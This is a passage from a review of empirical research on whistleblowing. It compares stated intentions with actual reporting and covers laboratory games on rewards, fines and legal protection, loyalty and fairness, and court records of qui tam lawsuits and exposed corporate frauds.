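According to Oelrich, the 2005 analysis found that sex, length of service and the organisation's climate were related differently to intending to report wrongdoing and to actually reporting it. Women and longer-serving employees were more likely to have reported real wrongdoing. Older people stated stronger intentions to report, but there were too few studies to compare this with their actual reporting. People who feared retaliation stated weaker intentions.

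The correlations with action may be weaker because of how the studies are designed, even if these characteristics matter just as much in real life. Researchers usually measure intention on a scale and action as a yes or no, which discards information. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.40 with willingness to report, and the most willing 30 per cent of people report. If willingness follows a bell curve, the trait's correlation with actual reporting will be about 0.30. Scenarios also present everyone with the same offence, while real observers have seen anything from padded expenses to a danger to life. That variety makes the effect of any one trait harder to detect.

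Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also had to compare studies that used different questions and kinds of participants. Their result is good evidence that studies of intending to report and studies of actual reporting differ, but weaker evidence that people's reasons change when they face a real decision.

### Age, sex, tenure and commitment

Findings on personal characteristics are inconsistent even among studies that measure the same thing. On sex, Vadera and colleagues cite an analysis of federal employees in which men reported more, the 2005 meta-analysis in which women did, and at least four studies that found no difference. In the newer review by Nicholls and colleagues, women had stronger intentions to report in five studies and men did in seven. These counts weight every study equally, although the studies in the review ranged from 5 to 42,020 participants.

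Some of the disagreement about age comes from differences in what researchers counted as reporting. One study cited by Vadera and colleagues found that older workers were more likely to file discrimination claims, which concern harm to themselves. Another, in China, found that older employees were less likely to report internally.

The effect of tenure seems to depend on the reporting channel. Vadera and colleagues conclude that longer-serving employees tend to report internally more often and externally less often, though several studies found no relationship. Newcomers may not know whom to tell inside the company and have less invested in protecting it. A researcher who combines internal and external reports could find no effect of tenure because the two effects cancel out.

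Commitment to the employer is even harder to interpret. Federal whistleblowers in the 1992 survey said they were committed to their jobs and satisfied with them, but neither attitude predicted external reporting in a study of college students. As described earlier, management accountants with moderate commitment had the strongest intentions to report, and a test for only a straight-line relationship would miss that pattern.

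A more consistent predictor is whether people regard reporting as part of their job. Vadera and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Miceli and Near that found this link in data on federal employees, internal auditors and women in the federal government who had experienced sexual harassment. In research on reporting by peers, seeing reporting as part of the job predicted both the inclination to report and actual reports. This is useful to employers because job descriptions are easier to change than personalities. However, people who have reported may say afterwards that it was their duty.

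Vadera and colleagues also describe whistleblowers as performing better and holding more senior positions. But three of the supporting studies used different rounds of the federal surveys, so their shared finding may not apply to other employers. At least five other studies found no such association.

Situational factors predict reporting more consistently. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2024) lists the severity of the offence and a climate that approves of reporting among the factors that raise reporting rates.

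### Reporting a friend and reporting a boss

The 2005 meta-analysis found a strong positive correlation between closeness to the wrongdoer and intention to report. This surprised the researchers. Most people would expect the opposite, since reporting a friend feels like betrayal.

Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, suspected that "closeness" combined two different things, being friends with a colleague and holding a similar rank. They pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, in which researchers randomly varied how close the wrongdoer was. All the experiments measured intentions to report.

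Friendship and similar ties made people less willing to report (effect size −0.46), while closeness in rank made them more willing (0.34). Each effect size is the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread of individual answers. An effect of −0.46 means the average participant faced with a personally close wrongdoer was less willing to report than about 68 per cent of those faced with a distant one.

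In all seven experiments on rank, participants were more willing to report a peer than a superior. The results for personal ties varied much more. The effect was −1.17 when American students considered reporting a family member rather than a fellow student, but only −0.12 when online participants considered reporting a colleague who had exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children. The difference may reflect the strength of the tie, the seriousness of the offence or both.

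Batolas and colleagues report an overall effect of −0.21, which they describe as no effect in one place and as significant in another. The inconsistency matters little, because the average combines opposite effects and depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run.

Rank alone probably doesn't explain the 2005 result. An effect size of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, which is fairly weak. Another possible explanation is that people who work near a wrongdoer have better evidence. An experiment would remove that advantage, because a scenario gives everyone the same evidence.

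The same employee often faces both effects, because friendships form most easily between colleagues of equal rank. An engineer may hesitate to report a friend of her own rank out of loyalty, and to report the head of her division because he can end her career. Batolas and colleagues suggest that this dilemma may help explain why so many witnesses stay silent. They found no experiments in which the observer was senior to the wrongdoer.

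### What students predicted and what they did

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) is the clearest demonstration that people overstate their willingness to report. The researchers observed 149 students in a laboratory at VU University in Amsterdam.

An experimenter told each student that he planned to study sensory deprivation. He said that participants in an earlier trial had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two asked him to. He wanted the student to write an enthusiastic message encouraging fellow students to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He added that a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted students' views. He gave the student three minutes alone to think, then seven minutes alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox and the committee's forms. The student could write the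 message, refuse, or report the study anonymously by ticking a box on a form and posting it.

A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied without reporting | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
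| Refused without reporting | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Students predicted other people's behavior more accurately than their own, but both predictions were far from what happened. Of the 149 participants, 123 wrote the message, including nine of the 14 who reported the study.

Reporting carried little risk in this experiment. The students had no job to lose and could report anonymously, so fear of dismissal can't explain the gap. Bocchiaro and colleagues emphasise the pressure to do what an authority expects, and participants who complied often said they had simply done the task.

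A lack of courage does not explain all of the 55-point gap between predicted and actual reporting. Attention may also explain part of it. The people making predictions read about the setting at leisure, whereas participants had to work out that the forms offered a way to object. According to the experimenter, many of those who refused lost interest in their surroundings afterwards, and Bocchiaro and colleagues think they may not have realised they could do more. Others could reasonably have assumed that the committee was already dealing with the matter.

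The three groups did not differ significantly on six personality traits or on how they weighed other people's interests against their own. With 14 whistleblowers, however, the experiment could have detected only large differences, and Bocchiaro and colleagues recommend a sample of more than 250.

They also found a hint that whistleblowers had stronger religious faith, but called it only a trend because no individual group differed clearly from chance. Nicholls and colleagues' review lists this result as a positive link between faith and the intention to report. It thus presents a tentative finding about behaviour as a firmer one about intention, which is a risk in any review that sorts hundreds of papers by theme.

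### Whether intention studies are still useful

Bocchiaro and colleagues concluded that scenario studies give misleading results about complex and unfamiliar situations, but accepted that scenarios may suit familiar ones. Oelrich tested a more familiar situation by asking employees about their own workplaces.

In 2017 Oelrich surveyed 1,416 people in China, Germany and Russia who worked for private companies with at least 100 employees. He asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at work. Nearly a fifth had, and he asked them whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To compare the groups, he scored actual reporting as 5 and not reporting as 1.

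Real observers averaged 2.70, which means that about 42 per cent of them had reported. The hypothetical group averaged 3.35, or a stated chance of reporting of about 59 per cent if the five answers represent even steps from 0 to 100 per cent. This rough conversion suggests a gap of about 16 points, far smaller than the one in Amsterdam. This may be because employees who imagine a fraud at their own company know their managers and have some idea of what would follow.

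Oelrich then examined whether the same factors predicted intention and action. Each figure below is the change in the five-point score associated with a one-step increase in a factor, holding the other factors constant.

| Factor | Intention (906 people) | Actual reporting (215 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance measures | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Fear of retaliation | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.07, not significant |
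| Being a woman | 0.10, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Rank | 0.01, not significant | 0.12, not significant |
| Length of service | −0.04, not significant | −0.09, not significant |

Compliance measures and fear mattered in both groups, and age was the only factor that predicted one outcome but not the other. Oelrich concludes that intention studies can identify which factors matter, but that people underestimate how strongly those factors would affect them. He had expected this from psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which intentions and actions diverge when people misjudge how difficult an action will be.

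The evidence for the second part of his conclusion is weaker than for the first. Real observers could score only 1 or 5, so their scores were more spread out, which alone makes their coefficients larger. Dividing each coefficient by the spread of scores in its group nearly removes the difference for compliance measures, leaving 0.26 for intention and 0.30 for action. The coefficient for fear is still more than twice as large in real decisions, at −0.16 against −0.07. But in another of Oelrich's tests, which kept only the "very likely" and "very unlikely" answers from the hypothetical group, the difference for fear was small enough that it could be due to chance.

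Even so, his results do not support the idea that workplace factors matter less once a decision is real. His survey is better evidence on that point than the 2005 comparison because both of its groups answered closely matched questions. But he did not assign people to the groups at random, and those who had kept quiet about a real fraud may have remembered more fear than they felt at the time.

His measure of fear also covers more than retaliation. One of its three questions was whether respondents feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, and another was about confidentiality. A high score may therefore reflect the sense of futility that federal employees described. Compliance measures did not reduce these fears, although people at companies with such measures reported more.

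The findings on rank need similar caution. With 215 people who had actually observed wrongdoing, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative effect of rank on reporting to a moderate positive one. They therefore don't rule out the theory that powerful employees report more, although Oelrich takes them as evidence against it.

Oelrich warns against applying his results to other kinds of wrongdoing. An employee worried about a lawful but dangerous product would probably have answered "no" to his first question and joined the hypothetical group. Research on "safety voice", or speaking up constructively about workplace safety to prevent accidents, is closer to that employee's situation because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. *See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, pooled 49 studies of safety voice with 50,856 participants, well over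 twice as many as the 2005 meta-analysis. But a worker who points out a loose guard rail usually accuses nobody and asks only for a cheap repair, while an employee who tells the board that the company's main product is unsafe may be asking the company to give up its income.

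## Experiments on rewards, protection and loyalty

Surveys can't show whether strong compliance measures cause employees to report wrongdoing, because companies that have them differ from others in many ways. In an experiment, researchers assign people to different rules at random and compare what they do. The researchers also know about every offence, including the ones nobody reported.

### How a laboratory whistleblowing game works

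Most of these experiments are games played for small sums of money. A manager can gain by harming other players. An employee learns what the manager did and can report it, but loses money by doing so. The researchers change one rule, for example by adding a reward, and see how the reporting rate changes.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a game of this kind with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A manager and two employees formed a firm, and six other participants played members of the public. The employees solved addition problems to earn money for themselves and for a shared fund. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. The manager then received half of the fund and each employee a quarter, so the employees also profited from the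 offence. Reporting cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back. An employee who cared only about money would therefore never report without a reward.

Butler and colleagues asked each employee in advance whether they would report their manager for breaking the law. Only about 8 per cent of the 103 managers broke it, so waiting for real offences would have produced very little data. The answers were binding, so an employee who said yes could end up paying for it. This makes them better evidence than answers to a hypothetical scenario, though the employees still chose calmly, before any offence had occurred.

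The game leaves out much of what makes reporting hard at work. The stakes are a few dollars and the session ends within 90 minutes, so nobody risks a career. The employee also knows for certain that the manager broke a stated rule and how much the victims lost, so the game skips the first of the 1985 model's four decisions, whether the activity is wrong. The direction of an effect found in such a game is more likely to hold at work than its size. A guaranteed $5 reward easily covers a $2.50 cost, but few employees who risk their salaries can count on a reward that covers the loss.

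### Rewards, duties and fines

A government that wants more employees to report wrongdoing can protect those who do, pay them, require them to report or fine them for staying silent. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared these approaches in a series of experimental surveys. Participants imagined discovering that their employer was committing fraud, and the surveys varied only the law that applied.

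According to the summary in *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016), the law made little difference to participants who already had a strong internal motivation to report. Those with a weak motivation were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. Schmolke and Utikal consider the differences between the legal approaches too small to settle policy questions. Like the Amsterdam students, participants also predicted that they would report more often than other people would.

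Schmolke and Utikal ran an experiment with 505 participants, who played for real money in groups of five. Each player started with 100 points, and each point was worth 5 euro cents. Player A could change the distribution so that A and B had 120 points each, C had 60, and D and E still had 100. B, C and D learned of the change, and each chose whether to tell E. The computer picked one of the three at random and carried out that player's choice. If E was told, E could take points from A.

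The researchers varied what happened to the player whom the computer picked:

| Version | Participants | Points if the player reports | Points if the player stays silent | Advantage of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 85 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Duty to report | 85 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Low reward | 80 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| High reward | 90 | +44 | 0 | +44 |
| Low fine | 75 | −6 | −10 | +4 |
| High fine | 90 | −6 | −50 | +44 |

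Fines increased reporting the most, even though a fine and a reward of the same size make reporting better than staying silent by the same amount. Schmolke and Utikal had predicted this because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount. Players who dislike risk also have a reason to report under a fine, since reporting limits what they can lose.

Telling players in the instructions that they were obliged to inform E also increased reporting, although this duty changed nobody's payoff. The researchers assigned the duty at random before anyone chose, so the result can't come from players deciding afterwards that reporting was their duty, as people in the earlier surveys may have done.

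Fines would be harder to use than rewards outside the laboratory. An authority can fine someone for silence only if it finds out that they knew, and it needs whistleblowers because it lacks such information. A reward gives people a reason to come forward even if the authority has never heard of them.

Players harmed by the switch were more likely to report it than players who had gained or were unaffected. In a second experiment, with 364 participants, the harmed players reported more often when the player with the power to punish had also lost money. This may matter for internal reporting, because a company often profits from misconduct in the short run and its employees may doubt that it will punish the culprit. Schmolke and Utikal published both experiments in the *Journal of Business Economics* in 2025.

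Other laboratory studies they review also found that financial rewards increase reporting. Breuer (2013) found that bystanders reported tax evasion more often when they could earn a reward, and that larger rewards had larger effects. Stikeleather (2016) found that rewards increased the reporting of theft from a company. Employees on higher wages also reported more, so an employer that already pays higher wages gains less by adding rewards.

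### Public approval and money

Whistleblowers may also care what the public thinks of them. Butler and colleagues asked whether a reward would make the public see a whistleblower as a "greedy snitch" rather than a hero, and so discourage potential whistleblowers from coming forward.

They varied three features of their game. Some employees received $5 for reporting, which left them $2.50 better off. In some sessions, members of the public could send a whistleblower a smiling, frowning or neutral face. In some sessions, the public knew that the manager's offence had cost them money, while in others only the firms knew. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

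| Setting | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Rewards increased reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings. Averaged over sessions with and without rewards, allowing messages lowered reporting by about 16 points when the public did not know about its losses and raised reporting by about the same amount when the public knew. Employees apparently expected people to approve of a whistleblower if they knew they had been harmed, and to disapprove if they didn't.

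When the public knew about its losses, the prospect of being judged made employees much more willing to report if they would receive a reward, but made no significant difference if they would receive nothing. The results did not support the fear that rewarded employees would hold back to avoid being seen as greedy snitches.

The reward had no effect when the public knew about its losses but could not send messages. Butler and colleagues suggest that visible harm gives employees a moral reason to report and that payment displaced this reason. If so, visible harm should have noticeably raised reporting when there was no reward, but the rate was only 23 per cent, against 19 per cent when the harm was hidden. Each figure in the table comes from just 20 to 34 employees, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this exception.

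These results bear on whether to keep a whistleblower's name from the public. According to Butler and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission protects its informants' identities, while the False Claims Act exposes whistleblowers by requiring a court case. The researchers' results suggest that publicity would do the most harm in cases such as insider trading, where the public may not notice that anyone has lost money.

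### When payment weakens the moral motive

Psychologists and economists use the term "crowding out" for the idea that payment can weaken a person's moral reasons for acting. In the inequality set out earlier, a reward adds a term to the left side but may also shrink M, the moral satisfaction of having spoken. Suppose M is 10 units and any offer of money reduces it to 2. A reward of 5 then leaves the employee with 7 units in total, less than the original 10, while a reward of 50 leaves her with 52. Small rewards are therefore the most likely to discourage reporting.

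Butler and colleagues note that even modest payments increased reporting in Schmolke and Utikal's game. But the game gave participants little moral motivation for payments to crowd out, since the instructions avoided any mention of wrongdoing, and even the low reward more than covered the cost of reporting.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment with a more realistic story, in which participants, including auditors and accountants, read about the discovery of a fraud. The study focused on reward programmes that pay only above a minimum amount, and found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in some circumstances. According to the crowding-out theory, such a programme may teach employees to think of reporting as something people do for money. An employee who then discovers a fraud too small to qualify would have no prospect of payment and a weaker moral motive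 than before.

*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education, which found that moral concerns can reverse the effect of a financial incentive. Fiorin suggests that people may find it unacceptable to be paid for harming a peer. The experiment is better evidence about workplaces than a game among students, because the participants were employees whose colleagues could suffer. But the reports were about peers, and employees may feel differently about being paid to expose an executive.

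### How protection can weaken the signal

Legal protection lowers the cost of reporting for an employee who has seen wrongdoing. It also gives an employee who has seen nothing, but expects to be dismissed for poor work, a reason to make a report. If the authority that receives these reports can't tell them apart, the share that are true determines whether investigating them is worthwhile:

true share = (f × t) ÷ [(f × t) + ((1 − f) × m)]

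Here f is the share of firms breaking the law, t is the reporting rate of employees at those firms and m is the reporting rate of employees at law-abiding firms. Protection raises both t and m. The share of reports that are true falls if m rises by a larger proportion than t.

In this example with invented numbers, 100 firms each have one employee who would know about any fraud, and 40 of the firms are committing fraud. An investigation takes the authority 20 units of staff time, and exposing a fraud is worth 30 units. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the reports are true.

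Without protection, half of the employees at the fraudulent firms report, which makes 20 true reports. At the 60 honest firms, 5 per cent of employees report, which adds 3 meritless reports. So 20 of the 23 reports, or 87 per cent, are true, and the authority investigates all 23.

The government then protects everyone who reports. The reporting rate rises to 90 per cent at the fraudulent firms and 45 per cent at the honest ones, giving 36 true reports and 27 meritless ones. The authority receives 16 more true reports than before, but the share of reports that are true falls to 57 per cent, so it stops investigating and exposes no fraud.

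One way to avoid this outcome is to protect employees only if an investigation confirms their reports. Employees at honest firms then gain nothing by reporting. If their reporting rate returns to 5 per cent while the rate at fraudulent firms stays at 90 per cent, 36 out of 39 reports are true, or 92 per cent, and the authority again has reason to investigate.

That design leaves an honest but mistaken employee without protection. A cheap preliminary check of reports could avoid this. If it removed two-thirds of the 27 meritless reports and none of the true ones, 80 per cent of the remaining reports would be true, and the government could keep protecting everyone who had reported.

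### Testing protection in the laboratory

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this argument with about 650 participants in Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a third party. An employee saw what the employer had done and could file a report. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to investigate. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost the round's 40-point wage.

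Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire. Employers almost always dismissed them when they could, so these employees had much to gain from protection. The other half were more productive than a replacement. Without protection, employers dismissed 30 per cent of these employees when they reported, compared with 1 per cent when they did not, which suggests that some people will punish a whistleblower even when it costs them money.

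The table compares a version without protection and one in which any report protected the employee from dismissal.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real offence | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported a real offence | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when there was no offence | 23% | 81% |
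| More productive employees who reported when there was no offence | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Offences that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection increased true reports, but meritless reports rose by a much larger proportion, so the share of reports that were true fell from just above two-thirds to below it. Below two-thirds, prosecutors lost more points on average by investigating a report than by ignoring it. A prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating an innocent employer or ignoring a guilty one, 10 by investigating a guilty one, and none by ignoring an innocent one. If s is the share of reports that are true, the average loss is 10s + 20(1 − s) from investigating and 20s from ignoring, and the two are equal when s is two-thirds.

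Employers did not break the rule less often under protection. In another version of the experiment, replacements were no better than the less productive employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. In that version, protection roughly doubled the reporting of real offences and deterred some employers from breaking the rule, but prosecutors again investigated only 65 per cent of reports, down from 94.

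Dilution does not fully explain why the prosecutors investigated less. Mechtenberg and colleagues added a version that protected employees only after an investigation, and another that protected them only if the investigation confirmed an offence. In the first version 54 per cent of reports were true, compared with 76 per cent in the second. Prosecutors investigated 79 per cent of reports in both, although they should have investigated far more often in the second if they were responding only to the quality of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how often reports are true whenever protection exists. If so, an authority might need to publish how often protected reports prove true, as well as screen out false ones.

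*Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the paper (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), attributed prosecutors' weak response to false claims and argued that stricter requirements for protection led to better reporting and deterrence. By 2020 Mechtenberg and colleagues were more cautious and did not recommend protecting only confirmed reports. They mention a German geriatric nurse who was dismissed although she had reported her employer truthfully. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights found in her favour. Reports are even harder to confirm when an employee warns of a disaster that has not yet happened, because an investigator may find nothing that settles who was right.

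Meritless reports are probably less common at work than in this game. Players faced no penalty for a false report, while real employees would have to consider their reputation and their next job. Every player who filed a meritless report also knew it was false. Outside the laboratory, many unsubstantiated reports are honest mistakes, and an authority may learn something useful from them.

### Hiding who reported

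Anonymity is another way to protect whistleblowers, but, as US inspectors general warned, wrongdoers can often guess who reported them. An investigation can also expose the employee. If an authority investigates a firm only after receiving a report about it, the manager can infer from the investigation that somebody talked.

The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) argue in a theoretical paper that investigators should therefore loosen the link between reports and investigations. For example, a regulator could inspect some firms at random and delay acting on some reports, so that a manager could infer little from an inspection about whether someone had reported the firm. The drawback is that the regulator spends time on innocent firms and lets some offences continue.

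Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment offers a limited test of secrecy. In the basic version with protection, the employer always learned whether the employee had reported. In the version that required an investigation, the employer found out only if an investigation took place. Employees reported at similar rates in both. However, the conditions for protection also changed, so the greater secrecy could have encouraged some employees while the less certain protection discouraged others. Few of the Amsterdam students chose to report anonymously when they had the option.

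### Fairness against loyalty

Money and protection had the least effect on people who already felt strongly about reporting. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) examines whether that feeling comes from how people weigh fairness, which requires treating a wrongdoer like anyone else, against loyalty, which requires standing by one's own group.

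In five studies, people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. Some other trait could explain both their values and their willingness, so the researchers also prompted some participants to endorse fairness and others loyalty. Schmolke and Utikal note that those prompted towards fairness were more willing to report, which suggests that the balance between the two values affects the decision.

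A brief prompt that changes people's stated willingness to blow the whistle may not change what they do when they have a real boss. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues conceded that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. They proposed that organisations emphasise fairness in their ethics codes and describe whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good.

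Butler and colleagues' game gives some evidence on loyalty with money at stake. Before the game, the three members of each firm solved arithmetic problems and guessed which of two artists had painted a picture, and all of them earned money whenever one of them was right. Some employees therefore earned much more than they would have from their own answers alone. An employee whose team had doubled her score was about 15 percentage points less willing to report than one whose team had added nothing. She may have felt indebted to her colleagues, but weaker players gained most from their teams, so the difference may also reflect ability.

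In 2019 the same research group published the analysis of US federal employees described earlier, in which moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal. Because those employees knew the survey was about ethics, Dungan, Young and Waytz also questioned 150 people from many professions who were told only that it was a workplace survey. Chicago Booth reports that the results were similar. Participants were poor at predicting how much concern for others and loyalty matter, and greatly overestimated how much features of the organisation matter.

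That finding should worry managers who design reporting programmes by intuition. It does not show that changing people's values would make them report, because the employees' values were not randomly assigned. Reporting a colleague may also lead someone to see herself as a person who cares about others.

More recently, Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) questioned whether loyalty and fairness are opposed, arguing that whistleblowers also choose between different loyalties. An engineer who reports a faulty brake may be disloyal to her team but loyal to her profession or to the drivers. They found that the decision depends on how abstractly a person thinks about the situation, and suggested that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may remove some of the barriers to reporting. On this view, a questionnaire that measures only how much someone values loyalty omits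 the most important factor, which is whom that person is loyal to.

### How groups treat people who report

Groups can benefit from members who report wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues cite experiments in which the chance to report made people more cooperative and less selfish. They also cite studies in which wrongdoers belittled those who spoke out against them.

How a whistleblower reports also affects how others see them. In two scenario studies from 2025 with 867 participants, Brotzeller varied whether an employee who saw wrongdoing stayed silent, reported internally, reported externally or went public. The choice changed which motives participants attributed to the employee, such as helping others, competing with them or doing a duty. Those motives were related to how participants judged the employee's character. An employee may therefore face different social consequences for disclosing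 the same facts to a newspaper rather than a manager.

Reuben and Stephenson (2013), in *Nobody likes a rat*, studied what happens when a group can act on such judgements. Participants could lie for personal gain, and fellow group members could report them. In groups with fixed membership, people reported lies often enough to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, even if nobody in the group was lying.

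A group of liars has reason to keep an informer out. Honest groups should have had less to fear, so their reaction suggests that people dislike informers for reasons besides self-interest, though these groups may also have expected to be tempted to lie later.

Reuben and Stephenson report that the shunning then helped dishonest groups to form, and that lying was common in them. Something similar may happen in a company whose teams choose their own members. The company can forbid managers to dismiss a whistleblower and still lose the benefit of her honesty, because no team with something to hide will take her.

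## Company and court records: what changes reporting in practice

The employees who appear in court files and enforcement records risked their jobs, far more than the few dollars at stake in a laboratory game. These records also cover events too rare for most surveys to capture, such as the exposure of a fraud that ruins a large company.

The main weakness of company and court records is that they include only wrongdoing that somebody has detected. Suppose employees know about 100 frauds, of which 30 are detected, five of them because employees reported them. Employees then exposed 17 per cent of the detected frauds but only 5 per cent of those they knew about. A researcher who has only the records can calculate only the first figure. The records are therefore poor evidence of how many observers keep quiet, but better evidence of whether reporting changes when a law, a payment or the cost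 of losing a job changes.

### Who exposes large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak cases, mainly those dismissed by judges or settled for less than $3 million. Companies that settle rarely admit wrongdoing, so some of the remaining cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

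For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press had celebrated as the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee. Share prices fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests they had usually found the right event.

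In 64 of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed most of the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
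| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed the largest share of the frauds, 17 per cent, even though this was not usually their job and few of them stood to gain from it. Dyck and colleagues point out that employees come across evidence at work, while outsiders have to search for it. The true share may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers.

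Employees exposed 27 of the frauds. Ten of them concealed their identity, and 14 of the other 17 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said his client would never work in corporate America again. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' fraud came out in another way. By contrast, no journalist who broke a story was demoted within a year, compared with 12 per cent of colleagues in similar positions.

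Dyck and colleagues think their figures understate the harm people usually suffer for reporting, because those who expected the worst would have kept quiet. Five of the 17 named employees had also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether these five were fired for complaining internally or spoke out because they were fired.

### Industries with and without rewards

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. These *qui tam* lawsuits are mainly available in industries that sell to the government, so Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where the government is a major customer, with all other industries. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere.

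Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the researchers tested two other differences. They found no sign that employees report more in heavily regulated industries. Having fewer layers of management did seem to affect reporting, possibly because employees learn more about their superiors' conduct, but allowing for this barely changed the gap between healthcare and other industries.

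The researchers did not test whether healthcare workers feel a stronger professional duty to report, although seeing reporting as part of the job is one of the more consistent predictors in other research. The numbers are also small. The published percentages are consistent with nine employee whistleblowers in 22 healthcare cases and 18 in the other 130 cases. Across all industries, only five of the 17 named employees had filed a *qui tam* lawsuit, so rewards may explain only part of the gap.

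Three of these lawsuits had ended by the time of the study, and the whistleblowers had received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after five to ten years. Other ways to profit from reporting were hard to find. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered his information to a short seller, a law firm, a newspaper and the government. He got a small consulting contract from the law firm and nothing from the others.

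### When courts raise the reward

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better way to separate the effect of money from the effect of working in a particular industry. It examines 5,138 *qui tam* lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. A whistleblower files a *qui tam* lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates, typically for about two years, before deciding whether to join. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone.

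Twelve federal appeals courts set rules that the lower courts in their regions must follow. Between 1994 and 2007, three of them made decisions that raised the amount a whistleblower could expect to receive. One court limited the government's power to interfere in settlements, another allowed whistleblowers to recover more than they first claimed, and the third allowed penalties far larger than the damage done.

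Dey and colleagues compared regions using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in lawsuits where the reward rose) − (change in lawsuits elsewhere)

If lawsuits rose by 17 per cent in the affected regions and by 10 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 7 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as a national scandal. Potential whistleblowers also had no control over when an appeals court would rule or which judges would hear the case, so the timing of the decisions was close to accidental for them.

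Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits where the reward had risen. The researchers found no matching fall elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their lawsuits to more generous regions, as they can when a company operates in several. A bigger concern is that the result depends on only three decisions. If something else had raised reporting in one of those regions at the same time, the researchers would have counted that increase as an effect of the reward.

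Critics also fear that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the authorities instead of telling their employer. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally barely changed, and their estimates suggest that any fall was no more than about 1.5 percentage points. The data cover only people who ended up in court, so they leave out employees whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report.

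### Weak and late reports

A larger reward could still attract more hopeless claims than good ones. Dey and colleagues were concerned about this in a 2019 version of their study because only 30 per cent of the lawsuits had ended in a settlement. They were more positive by 2021, when they had compared the lawsuits before and after the court decisions. In the affected regions, the Justice Department investigated each claim for 36.5 per cent longer on average, and the shares of lawsuits that it joined and that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points.

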